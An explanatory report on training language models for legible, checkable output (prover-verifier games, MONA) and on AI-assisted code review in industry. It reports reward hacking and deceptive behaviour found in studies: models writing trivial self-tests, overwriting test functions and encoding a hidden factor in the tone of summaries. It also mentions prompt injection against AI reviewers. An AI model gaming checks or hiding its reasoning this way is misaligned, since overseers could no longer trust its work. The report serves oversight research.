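The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution to a problem is to be correct. It stands in for a person who couldn't easily solve the problem alone. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles.

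| Player | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful prover | A correct solution that the verifier scores highly |
| Sneaky prover | An incorrect solution that the verifier scores highly |
| Verifier | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones |

In each round of training, the verifier first trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers. The prover then trains in both roles against that verifier. The sneaky prover's solutions that fooled the verifier are added to the next verifier's training examples, so that it learns to spot them. Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the collection of examples carries over.

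The sneaky prover's tricks became subtler. In the first round, the verifier gave a high score to a solution in which 45 + 90 = 110 and three hours is 150 minutes. Three rounds later, the sneaky prover wrote a solution about two friends who need to paint 1,150 square feet, using paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution sets up every step correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the friends buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

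The exact reward mattered. In the theory, a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get more. When the researchers trained the prover this way, it seemed to develop a different writing style for each role. A verifier can then do well by recognizing the style, without learning to find mistakes.

The version that worked best put more weight on being convincing. It gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier scored below average, whether or not the solution fit the role. A solution that scored above average earned its score if it fit the role and lost that amount if it didn't.

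The researchers also tried dropping the roles and rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool in some tests, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. That comparison came from a small pilot study with design flaws.

### Completeness, soundness and the equilibrium theorem

Completeness and soundness are strict versions of the two review rates (accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work), with no exceptions allowed. Let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score for a solution *z*, from 0 to 1. Kirchner and colleagues define the two properties as follows:

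- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, the solution *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every prover *s* in the same family of models, if *s*(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

The phrase "in the same family" limits soundness to provers of roughly the same size and design as the helpful prover, so a verifier could meet this definition and still accept a wrong answer from a more capable model.

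They treat the game as one in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. They prove that a verifier and helpful prover have both properties exactly when they are part of an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy.

Most of the proof shows that any failure would give some player a reason to change. If the verifier gave a positive score to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to it. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by giving a correct solution. If the verifier rejected a correct solution from the helpful prover, the verifier's own score would be below the maximum.

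The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and no known method is guaranteed to find one efficiently for neural networks. It also assumes that the prover can follow any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, but language models can represent only some rules and choose their words partly at random. Kirchner and colleagues therefore look for high rates instead of perfect ones in their experiments.

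Another limit is that these definitions count a solution as correct whenever its final answer matches the known one. A perfect verifier would therefore have to accept a solution containing two errors that cancel out, even though a person reviewing the reasoning should reject it.

### The verifier's size and the human test

The method worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small. Kirchner and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training.

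| Verifier's size compared with the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover was weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the verifier became harder to fool |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about a father's age concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the problems at all. When the prover and verifier are equal in size, the sneaky prover may be better able to predict the verifier's mistakes. It's possible that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

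The researchers then tested whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before this training, although the trained model solved far more problems. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) emphasizes that training solutions to be legible to weak models also made them more legible to people. This is encouraging because the game used no human ratings.

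The main study measured how well people noticed the helpful prover's own mistakes, however. The evidence on deliberately deceptive solutions comes from the flawed pilot, in which ten people had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's work fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. But the sneaky prover was trained to hide its mistakes, so a decline wouldn't be surprising. (A later section covers ordinary training that makes wrong work more persuasive.)

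### The legibility tax

In OpenAI's experiment, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy at about 60% with the prover-verifier game and 80% without it. The accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct is called the legibility tax.

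A loss of 20 points is hard for better reviewing to make up. Out of 1,000 problems, the less legible model gets 200 wrong and the legible one gets 400 wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the first model's errors, so 100 wrong answers get through. The reviewer would have to catch more than three-quarters of the second model's errors to let fewer through. Even then, the reviewer would have 200 fewer correct answers to accept. The tax could still be worth paying if a missed error is very costly and legibility helps reviewers a lot. (Review rules have costs outside training too, which a later section covers.)

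Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check may reduce its accuracy less than this experiment suggests. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested that one model could solve the problem without having to keep its work readable, and a second could rewrite the solution clearly.

### Solving first and translating afterward

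Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first train a solver only to get correct answers, then stop changing it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier to check. The translator must keep the solver's answer.

The game again includes a sneaky translator, which receives the correct answer and tries to write a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

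Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. The original definition requires the prover to solve every problem correctly, while theirs requires the verifier to accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, so a model can be checkable even if it gets some problems wrong. This seems closer to what a reviewer needs, since an agent that sometimes fails is still useful if people can tell when it has failed. Kim and Lee prove a similar equilibrium theorem, with the added condition that the translator always keeps the solver's answer.

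They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school math problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have done at least as well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the translated solutions are easier to check.

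The evidence for that is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee also observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured. They did not use human judges, so their study has no equivalent of OpenAI's 45-second test.

The 22.3% result also doesn't mean that the original game usually lowers accuracy by 35 points. Kim and Lee used small models, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. That size gap is much narrower than in the OpenAI experiments that worked. Their version of the original game also didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the loss. If so, letting one model think first and explain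 afterward might recover much of the accuracy without a separate translator.

### When the explanation leaves out how the answer was found

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning is entirely different. If the solver guessed the right answer, the translator could write a sound derivation that the solver never used, and the translation would still count as faithful.

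Kirchner and colleagues separate legibility, which lets someone check whether a solution is correct, from explainability, which concerns how the model actually reasoned. They note that an answer can have either one without the other. For a math problem, it hardly matters whether a legible solution reflects the model's reasoning, because a reviewer who can follow a valid derivation has good reason to accept the answer.

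An agent running experiments might try 20 versions of a method and report the best. A translator could turn its work into a clear account of the winning version, with the correct score, but leave out the other 19. An auditor would still need the original trace to find them.

Keeping the original reasoning separate and training only the translation to look good also gives the solver less reason to disguise its reasoning, which auditors can still consult. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the reasoning itself to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions.

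### Rewarding each step by approval

An agent that works in several steps can influence how people or programs will judge its later work. For example, it might write the tests that its own code has to pass. Google DeepMind's training method MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) aims to remove the incentive to exploit this influence.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the rewards for three steps, the training favors a first step that leads to a high total, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ (later rewards sometimes count for less). This teaches a model to plan ahead, but also to set up a trick in step one that raises the reward in step three.

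MONA adjusts the first step using only *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, has to judge the step itself, without seeing how the rest of the task turns out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this in *MONA* (2025) on two-step programming tasks. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct but, by design, not whether they covered enough cases. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training with ten random seeds for each method.

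A simplified example shows why the two methods teach different things. Good tests earn up to 0.1 and passing code earns up to 1. Suppose the code passes seven of ten varied tests, or all ten copies of an easy one:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for writing these tests: ordinary training | Credit for writing these tests: MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
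| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favors the easy tests, while MONA has no preference between them.

In the experiment, the model with ordinary training was clearly exploiting its tests after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned the list unchanged, which passed every test but would fail on almost any unsorted list. The model trained with MONA used Python's built-in sorting function. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model settled on repeating one test ten times and writing code that always returned the same value.

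The MONA model scored lower than the other model on the reward used in training, but higher on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had written. Farquhar and colleagues gave both models the same feedback, so the difference came from how the training assigned credit.

This experiment was artificial in some ways. The underlying model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA avoided teaching the model to write worse tests, but it didn't reward the model for covering more cases, because the test scorer ignored coverage. An overseer who wants thorough tests would need to reward them.

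### An account that hides the real reason

The second experiment in *MONA* is about misleading explanations. A model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model penalized any reference to nationality in the summary.

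With ordinary training, the model did better than should have been possible without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, two applicants who differed only in nationality each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described the Welsh applicant as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and the English applicant as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality.

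The MONA model scored close to the best result possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference. Its summaries therefore better reflected the basis for its decisions. The penalty for mentioning nationality seems to have contributed little. When the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions in one run, the model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality.

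A reviewer who read only one of these summaries would have been unlikely to notice the problem. The researchers found it by comparing many decisions while changing one fact at a time.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA can prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both because of this possible drawback and because people could still detect most reward hacking at the time.

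MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that in the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. This would have been the best strategy in the final experiment if they hadn't penalized long code.

Approval that depends on later results can bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a separate, unchanging model read each summary and make the decision, then used the result as the approval score. The summarizing model learned to influence that decision through its tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

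The overseer in a large project would probably be another trained model, but the first attempt to test this had a serious drawback. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a simple grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for double the reward.

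| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat, but it usually didn't finish the task either. The first two rows come from the original researchers' data, collected over about a million training steps. Heath's own runs used at most 3,072 steps, and the best one used 1,536, so the agent may not have had time to learn. The result doesn't show whether a learned overseer can be good enough to teach the task without reintroducing the cheating.

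### Extending the methods to code and long tasks

A prover-verifier game needs problems with known answers, because the training depends on identifying wrong solutions. School math has plenty of these problems, but a pull request rarely has one correct version to compare with. Kirchner and colleagues hoped to extend their method to coding. They also suggested training on subjects with known answers, hoping that legibility would carry over to other subjects. They tested only one set of math problems, so their experiment gives no evidence of such a carryover.

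Tests could replace known answers for code, but only if the model can't tamper with the tests. *Steering RL Training* rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems in a setting where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model learned to do this in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps. In evaluation, it exploited this loophole 79% of the time. A verifier trained on those test results would have learned to approve code that had never passed a real test.

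*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) avoids this problem by using a formal verifier, which checks a mathematical proof about the code. One part of the system proposes precise specifications, and a solver writes a program for each one, along with any proof the verifier needs. The verifier's results help train the solver and guide which specifications are proposed next. The experiments use Verus, which can verify programs written in a subset of Rust.

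Any program this verifier accepts meets the specification, so it is sound in a stronger sense than the small model in OpenAI's game. But the sorting program that returned an empty list also met its specification, and training on a specification like that would reward the solver for useless code. The method also produces programs that a machine can check, but they aren't necessarily easier for people to read.

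When developers use MONA for tasks with many steps, they have to decide how large a step should be. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, much as a team might choose the size of a pull request. An agent can hide a trick inside a step that is too large, while an overseer can't say much about the value of a very small step, such as a single click.

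In replies to questions about their post, Farquhar and colleagues discuss an agent that uses a computer. If each action is as small as clicking a button, they suggest grouping perhaps 100 actions into one step. They would also show the overseer the immediate result of a step, so that it can notice when the agent has opened the wrong page, and they think this is mostly safe. They expect such an agent to be useful but take no position on how it would compare with one trained on final outcomes.

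## The case against designing for human reading

Small changes, written reasons, logs and legible solutions are useful only if somebody reads them. Some engineers think that people can't keep up with agents however the work is arranged, and that teams should put their effort elsewhere. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) presents the most complete academic version of this argument.

Monperrus starts from evidence that people were never very good at finding deep bugs in review. Studies at Microsoft, done before agents existed, found that reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Agents make bugs harder to find because their code looks plausible whether or not it is correct. A hurried reviewer sees tidy code and passing tests, and approves the change. Changes still wait in queues for review, and developers at large organizations spend 10–15%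 of their working hours on it, but the team gets little assurance from it. Better formatting can't fix this for long if agents keep getting faster and readers don't. A team would do better to run machine checks on every change, limit how many users a bad change can reach, and make it quick to undo.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. But the paper has no new data, and some of its evidence also supports human review. The research that found reviewers poor at catching deep bugs also found that review spreads knowledge through a team. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on demand, but somebody would still have to read them.

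### Why Rootly dropped its size rule

For two years, Rootly required small pull requests, often stacked and at most a couple of hundred lines long. Then agents started writing most of its code, and by May 2026 AI was the main author of more than 80% of its pull requests, according to *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026).

An agent asked for a feature tends to build all of it at once, including database changes, tests and screens. Rootly asked its agents to deliver this work as stacks, which are series of pull requests that each build on the one before. The code was correct, but each pull request referred to code that didn't exist yet in the version it was based on, and comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions made in the fourth. Reviewers still had to understand the whole feature to judge any part of it, and it was now spread across five browser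 tabs.

These stacks seem to have been badly divided, since each layer should depend only on the layers below it, as in GitHub's search example. Rootly doesn't mention planning the layers first. Its experience is therefore better evidence against asking agents to split up whole features than against stacks in general.

Rootly also argues that a change's size is a poor guide to its danger. It worries most about "context bugs", where correct code acts on the wrong thing. Rousseau describes an agent that was moving the company's feature flags to a new provider. (A feature flag is a switch that keeps merged code turned off until someone enables it.) The agent flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system, and a feature stayed broken for hours in the company's test environment. The diff was clean and the tests passed. To spot the problem, a reviewer would have needed to know which of the two systems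 was in use then.

Rootly now labels each pull request as low, medium or high risk, based on what would happen if it broke. In its example, a 3,000-line change is low risk because it sits behind a flag, leaves the database structure and shared interfaces alone, and goes to internal users first. The reviewer checks that the flag covers the new code and approves. A 12-line change to an index, which helps a database find rows quickly, is high risk if the table has 50 million rows. It gets a careful review and is released outside busy hours, while someone watches the monitoring screens.

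At Rootly, an AI reviewer reads every pull request before a human does. It skips details like variable names and concentrates on what users would notice if the change had a bug. It also scores its own confidence, so the human reviewer knows where to look more closely. After the merge, Rootly uses a feature flag to turn the feature on for its own team, then a few customers, then 10% of all customers, and finally everyone. If something breaks, it turns the flag off.

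Gradual release works best against frequent, obvious faults. Suppose an online shop takes 5,000 orders a day, and new checkout code loses one order in 1,000. If 10% of orders go through the new code, it has a 61% chance of losing none on the first day. After full release, it loses about five a day. The flag also has to cover every path the new code can take. One of Rootly's own examples of a context bug is a flag that controls the code's normal path but not the path it takes after an error. In a 3,000-line change, such a gap could be hard to find without reading much of the code.

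Rootly gives no figures for incidents before and after it dropped the size rule. Rousseau says the bet on fast rollback is still at an early stage and writes, "I won't claim it works yet."

### Sorting changes by risk at Meta

Meta has tested risk-based review on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes with no person involved.

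RADAR first excludes some kinds of changes, such as changes to open-source code. A model then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes can continue, while the limit for many automated sources is 20% or 50%. Finally, a language model reads the code. It must rate its confidence that the change is safe as at least 8 out of 10 and find none of the listed warning signs, such as a logic error or a large structural change. Simple automated edits that follow a fixed, already approved rule can skip the last two steps.

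RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted (undone by a later change) a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these rates would be low even if its review caught nothing. Adams and colleagues don't report the rates for equally low-risk changes that people reviewed, which would be a fairer comparison.

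No risk score catches everything. In one example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% are spread among the changes that look safe, so people who read only the flagged changes cannot stop them.

The policy could still be an improvement. Suppose hurried reviewers who read everything catch 30% of the changes that would cause incidents, and the flagged tenth contains 60% of those changes. If reviewers read only that tenth and have time to catch 60% of the bad changes in it, they stop 36% overall (0.6 × 0.6). If the extra time raises their catch rate only to 40%, they stop 24%, and the team is worse off unless machine checks make up the difference. The case for risk tiers therefore depends heavily on how much better people review when they have less to read, which Meta's figures don't measure.

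### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team behind it has published the most detailed account of review with little human reading. Wang describes a goal that most pull requests should merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without raising the rate of reverts or incidents. A change passes through these layers:

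| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious code. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session |
| Required checks | Automated checks test the code on several platforms and package the product. Any failure blocks the merge |
| AI review | Agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the author sees those that survive, ranked by severity |
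| Security review | A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the merge |
| Human approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest shared code with the change added |
| Gradual release | Anthropic's employees use the change first, behind a flag. Users who get the newest version receive it before those on the stable version |
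| Recovery | The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, then fix the code, turn off the flag or revert the change |

Some files, including the code for billing and automatic updates, always need a person to review them, whatever the classifier decides, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to Wang's account. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, so other teams have to set this rule up deliberately. Anthropic also offers customers a version of the tiers. In *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve them.

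The team had to put limits on the AI reviewers too. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also tests the reviewer on cases made from past incidents, and drops any new prompt, tool or model that doesn't improve the reviewer's score.

From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the total number of reverts could still have risen. If a team goes from 1,000 merges with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, its reverts rise from 50 to 60.

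The revert rate also leaves out many mistakes. Engineers who fix a bug with a new change, or turn off the feature flag, may never revert the original. The rate also excludes security holes that nobody has found and code that works but makes the next feature harder to build. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells both the coding agent and the AI reviewer, and there is no comparison group. Better models or a larger share of easy changes could have lowered the revert rate even if the review process had no effect.

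Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports similar success. According to Rousseau, AI approves 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer, and downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Downtime is a better measure than reverts because it reflects harm to customers. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* adds that a person had approved every change that caused a past outage at Intercom. This is a weak argument for AI approval because, if people used to approve every change, they also approved the ones that caused outages.

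### A team that doesn't read its code

StrongDM has gone further than any of these companies. The rules for its three-person AI team forbid people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

The team started with ordinary tests, but its agents soon found shortcuts, such as code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish. It often kept these outside the codebase so that the agents couldn't write code to fit them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all simulated attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

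The agents built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other services that StrongDM's software connects to, so that thousands of scenarios could run every hour. An imitation that behaves differently from the real service could let faulty code pass. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team reduced this risk by requiring the imitations to work with widely used public software written for the real services.

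Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, but was surprised that it was building security software without reading the code. The product manages who has access to what, and it can have serious faults even if its average score is high. If 98% of simulated attempts are satisfactory, the other 2% might be slow responses, or they might give a former employee access to company files. McCarthy doesn't report defect rates or security incidents, so the account shows that a team can build working software this way, but not how safe that software is.

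It is also harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the imitation service used in the test. Existing law assumes that somebody looked at the work. Guidelines from Debian, which produces a widely used operating system, and from the security group OWASP take the opposite position to StrongDM's and require human review of every pull request.

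### What happens in ordinary teams

The companies above chose to publish their results, so they may not be typical. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. AI review was already common, and 82% of those surveyed had used it themselves.

Most reviewers in the study thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But none of the study's four measures of AI review use was linked to less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

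This result counts against the idea that a team can solve its review problem by buying an AI reviewer. The survey mostly measured AI as an aid to human reviewers, so it is weaker evidence against taking people out of some reviews, as Meta and the Claude Code team do, or against keeping human approval but spending less time on low-risk changes, as Rootly does. The study also had a small comparison group, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

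The survey also suggests that helping human readers is still worth doing. Asked to pick the two most helpful changes to their team's practices, 27% of respondents chose having authors review their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Only 11% chose blocking large or complex pull requests, which seems to support Rootly, but only 18% had used such a rule or seen one in use. If people picked only from practices they knew, about six in ten of those who knew size limits chose them. These are opinions about what helps, and some respondents may have had few practices to choose from.

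*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also supports the critics. It tracked 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their merged pull requests. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet reverts and fixes after merging did not become more common. Careful human reading may have been catching fewer problems than people assumed, or the AI reviewers may have made up for the decline in human review.

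Outside companies like these, less human review doesn't necessarily mean more machine review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no review from a person or an AI, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human involvement. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, and automated tests may have run, but this is still far less checking than Anthropic's eight layers.

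Agents' work doesn't seem to get less human attention than people's work, though. In projects that had both, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human ones. Counting human comments can therefore overstate how much people are evaluating the work.

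### When the writer and reviewer share a blind spot

An AI reviewer can miss a bug for the same reason that the agent wrote it. Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of bugs. Three independent reviewers would together miss only 6%. But if half of the bugs that a single reviewer misses are ones that no copy of the model can detect, three copies would still miss 21%, and a hundred copies would miss 20%. Voting in the Claude Code process doesn't solve this, because it can remove false alarms but can't find a bug that no agent reported.

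According to paddo, every reviewer in that process is Claude. In paddo's own work, a model from another company also reviews the code. Over five weeks, 51 of these second reviews covered changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files.

The figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some of them entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also judged which of the second model's findings were real. But paddo saw a similar pattern in separate trials, where one version of Claude failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a change and a Google model passed them every time. Adding a second model doesn't fully solve the problem, since no company's model passed the tests for one of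 the other changes.

Monperrus also recommends using reviewers based on different models and training them to flag uncertain judgments. The paper concedes that attackers could hide instructions in a pull request telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and that no complete defense exists. Different models may well be vulnerable to different tricks, but an attacker can try several.

Because tests can also rest on the same misunderstandings as the code, Rousseau proposes assigning the tests to a separate agent told to look for ways to break the code. This should help with careless assumptions, but if both agents receive a specification with the wrong delivery threshold, both will use the wrong number.

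### Faults that nobody can reverse

Fast rollback limits harm only when restoring the old code undoes the damage. Rousseau's list of recent AI failures includes an agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds and a breach that exposed 46.5 million chat messages. A company can restore a database if it has a backup, but it can't make exposed messages private again. An agent can also do this kind of damage by acting directly on a live system, where there is no pull request to review or feature flag to turn off. In these cases, limits on what agents can access matter more than careful reading or fast rollback.

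Rootly accepts that changes to stored data still need a proper plan for undoing them. One of its examples is a database change that deletes a column that another program still uses. Reverting the code restores the instructions for using the column but not the data it held.

Slow faults are also difficult to undo. If a team merges 200 changes a day and discovers a bad design decision after a month, thousands of changes may already sit on top of it. Turning off the original feature could break whatever now depends on it. Monperrus argues that teams should settle such decisions in design documents and separate architecture reviews. That would catch a poor plan, but an agent might still make an important design choice in code that nobody reads.

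### Losing track of how the software works

Code review also teaches people about the system, and machine checks don't replace that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team has described working without anyone who keeps a complete mental model of its code. Before agents, large codebases often had no such person either, but teams could usually find someone who understood the part that had broken.

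There are signs that this is changing at Microsoft. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors are now more often unable to explain their own changes, and 26% said less often. Most respondents (62%) said reviews felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One developer who had built a review agent was reluctant to let it run alone, because reviewing was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

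This understanding matters most when the automated layers fail, because somebody then has to work out which of many recent changes caused the problem, whether that change is safe to undo, and what else depends on it. Rousseau points out that the records may not help much, because agents usually act under the account of the person running them. The log may list an engineer who never saw the code, without showing which agent wrote it.

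## Do these structures help reviewers find errors?

Small changes, tests and written reasons strengthen the case for keeping human reviewers if they help reviewers find errors they would otherwise miss. If these structures only make reviewing more pleasant, the critics have a better argument for spending the effort elsewhere.

Experiments on reviewers usually measure some combination of how many planted errors people find, how often they flag correct code, how long they take, and how well they understand the change. A better layout can improve one of these without affecting the others.

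### Splitting a tangled change

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of splitting. The participants were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They reviewed code from JPacman, an arcade game clone of about 3,000 lines that Delft University of Technology uses to teach software testing. Everyone first added three features to the game, so they knew the code before reviewing it.

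The change under review did two unrelated things. It gave one of the game's enemies a new way to choose its moves, and it moved code that all the enemies used into one shared place. The researchers planted three bugs in the edits, which covered about 100 lines in seven files. Fourteen people received everything as one tangled pull request, while the other 14 received two, one for each purpose.

| | One tangled request | Two separate requests | *p* |
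|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05, so only the difference in false alarms is significant. The two groups understood the purpose of the change about equally well, although people with separate requests rated it as better organized.

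In screen recordings, people who received the separate requests opened more of the related files before commenting, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One reviewer of the tangled request complained that only one class used a certain method, but the other enemy classes used it too, as the reviewer could have seen in the neighboring files.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The tangled group found an average of 1.4 bugs per person. A rough 95% interval for the effect of splitting runs from 0.8 fewer bugs per person to 0.4 more, so the data are consistent with either a considerable loss or a gain of about a quarter.

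The false-alarm result is fragile too. The published effect size implies that six people in the tangled group and one in the other group each raised one false alarm. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, gives a *p* of about 0.08 for those counts. The researchers also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely.

The setting limits what we can learn from the experiment about agents. Google calls 100 lines a reasonable size for a change, so even the tangled version was small, and reviewers who had just worked on a 3,000-line program could remember a good part of it. The experiment tested separating two purposes in a short change, so it doesn't show what happens when someone divides a feature as large as GitHub's 1,721-line product search, where each layer also depends on the one below.

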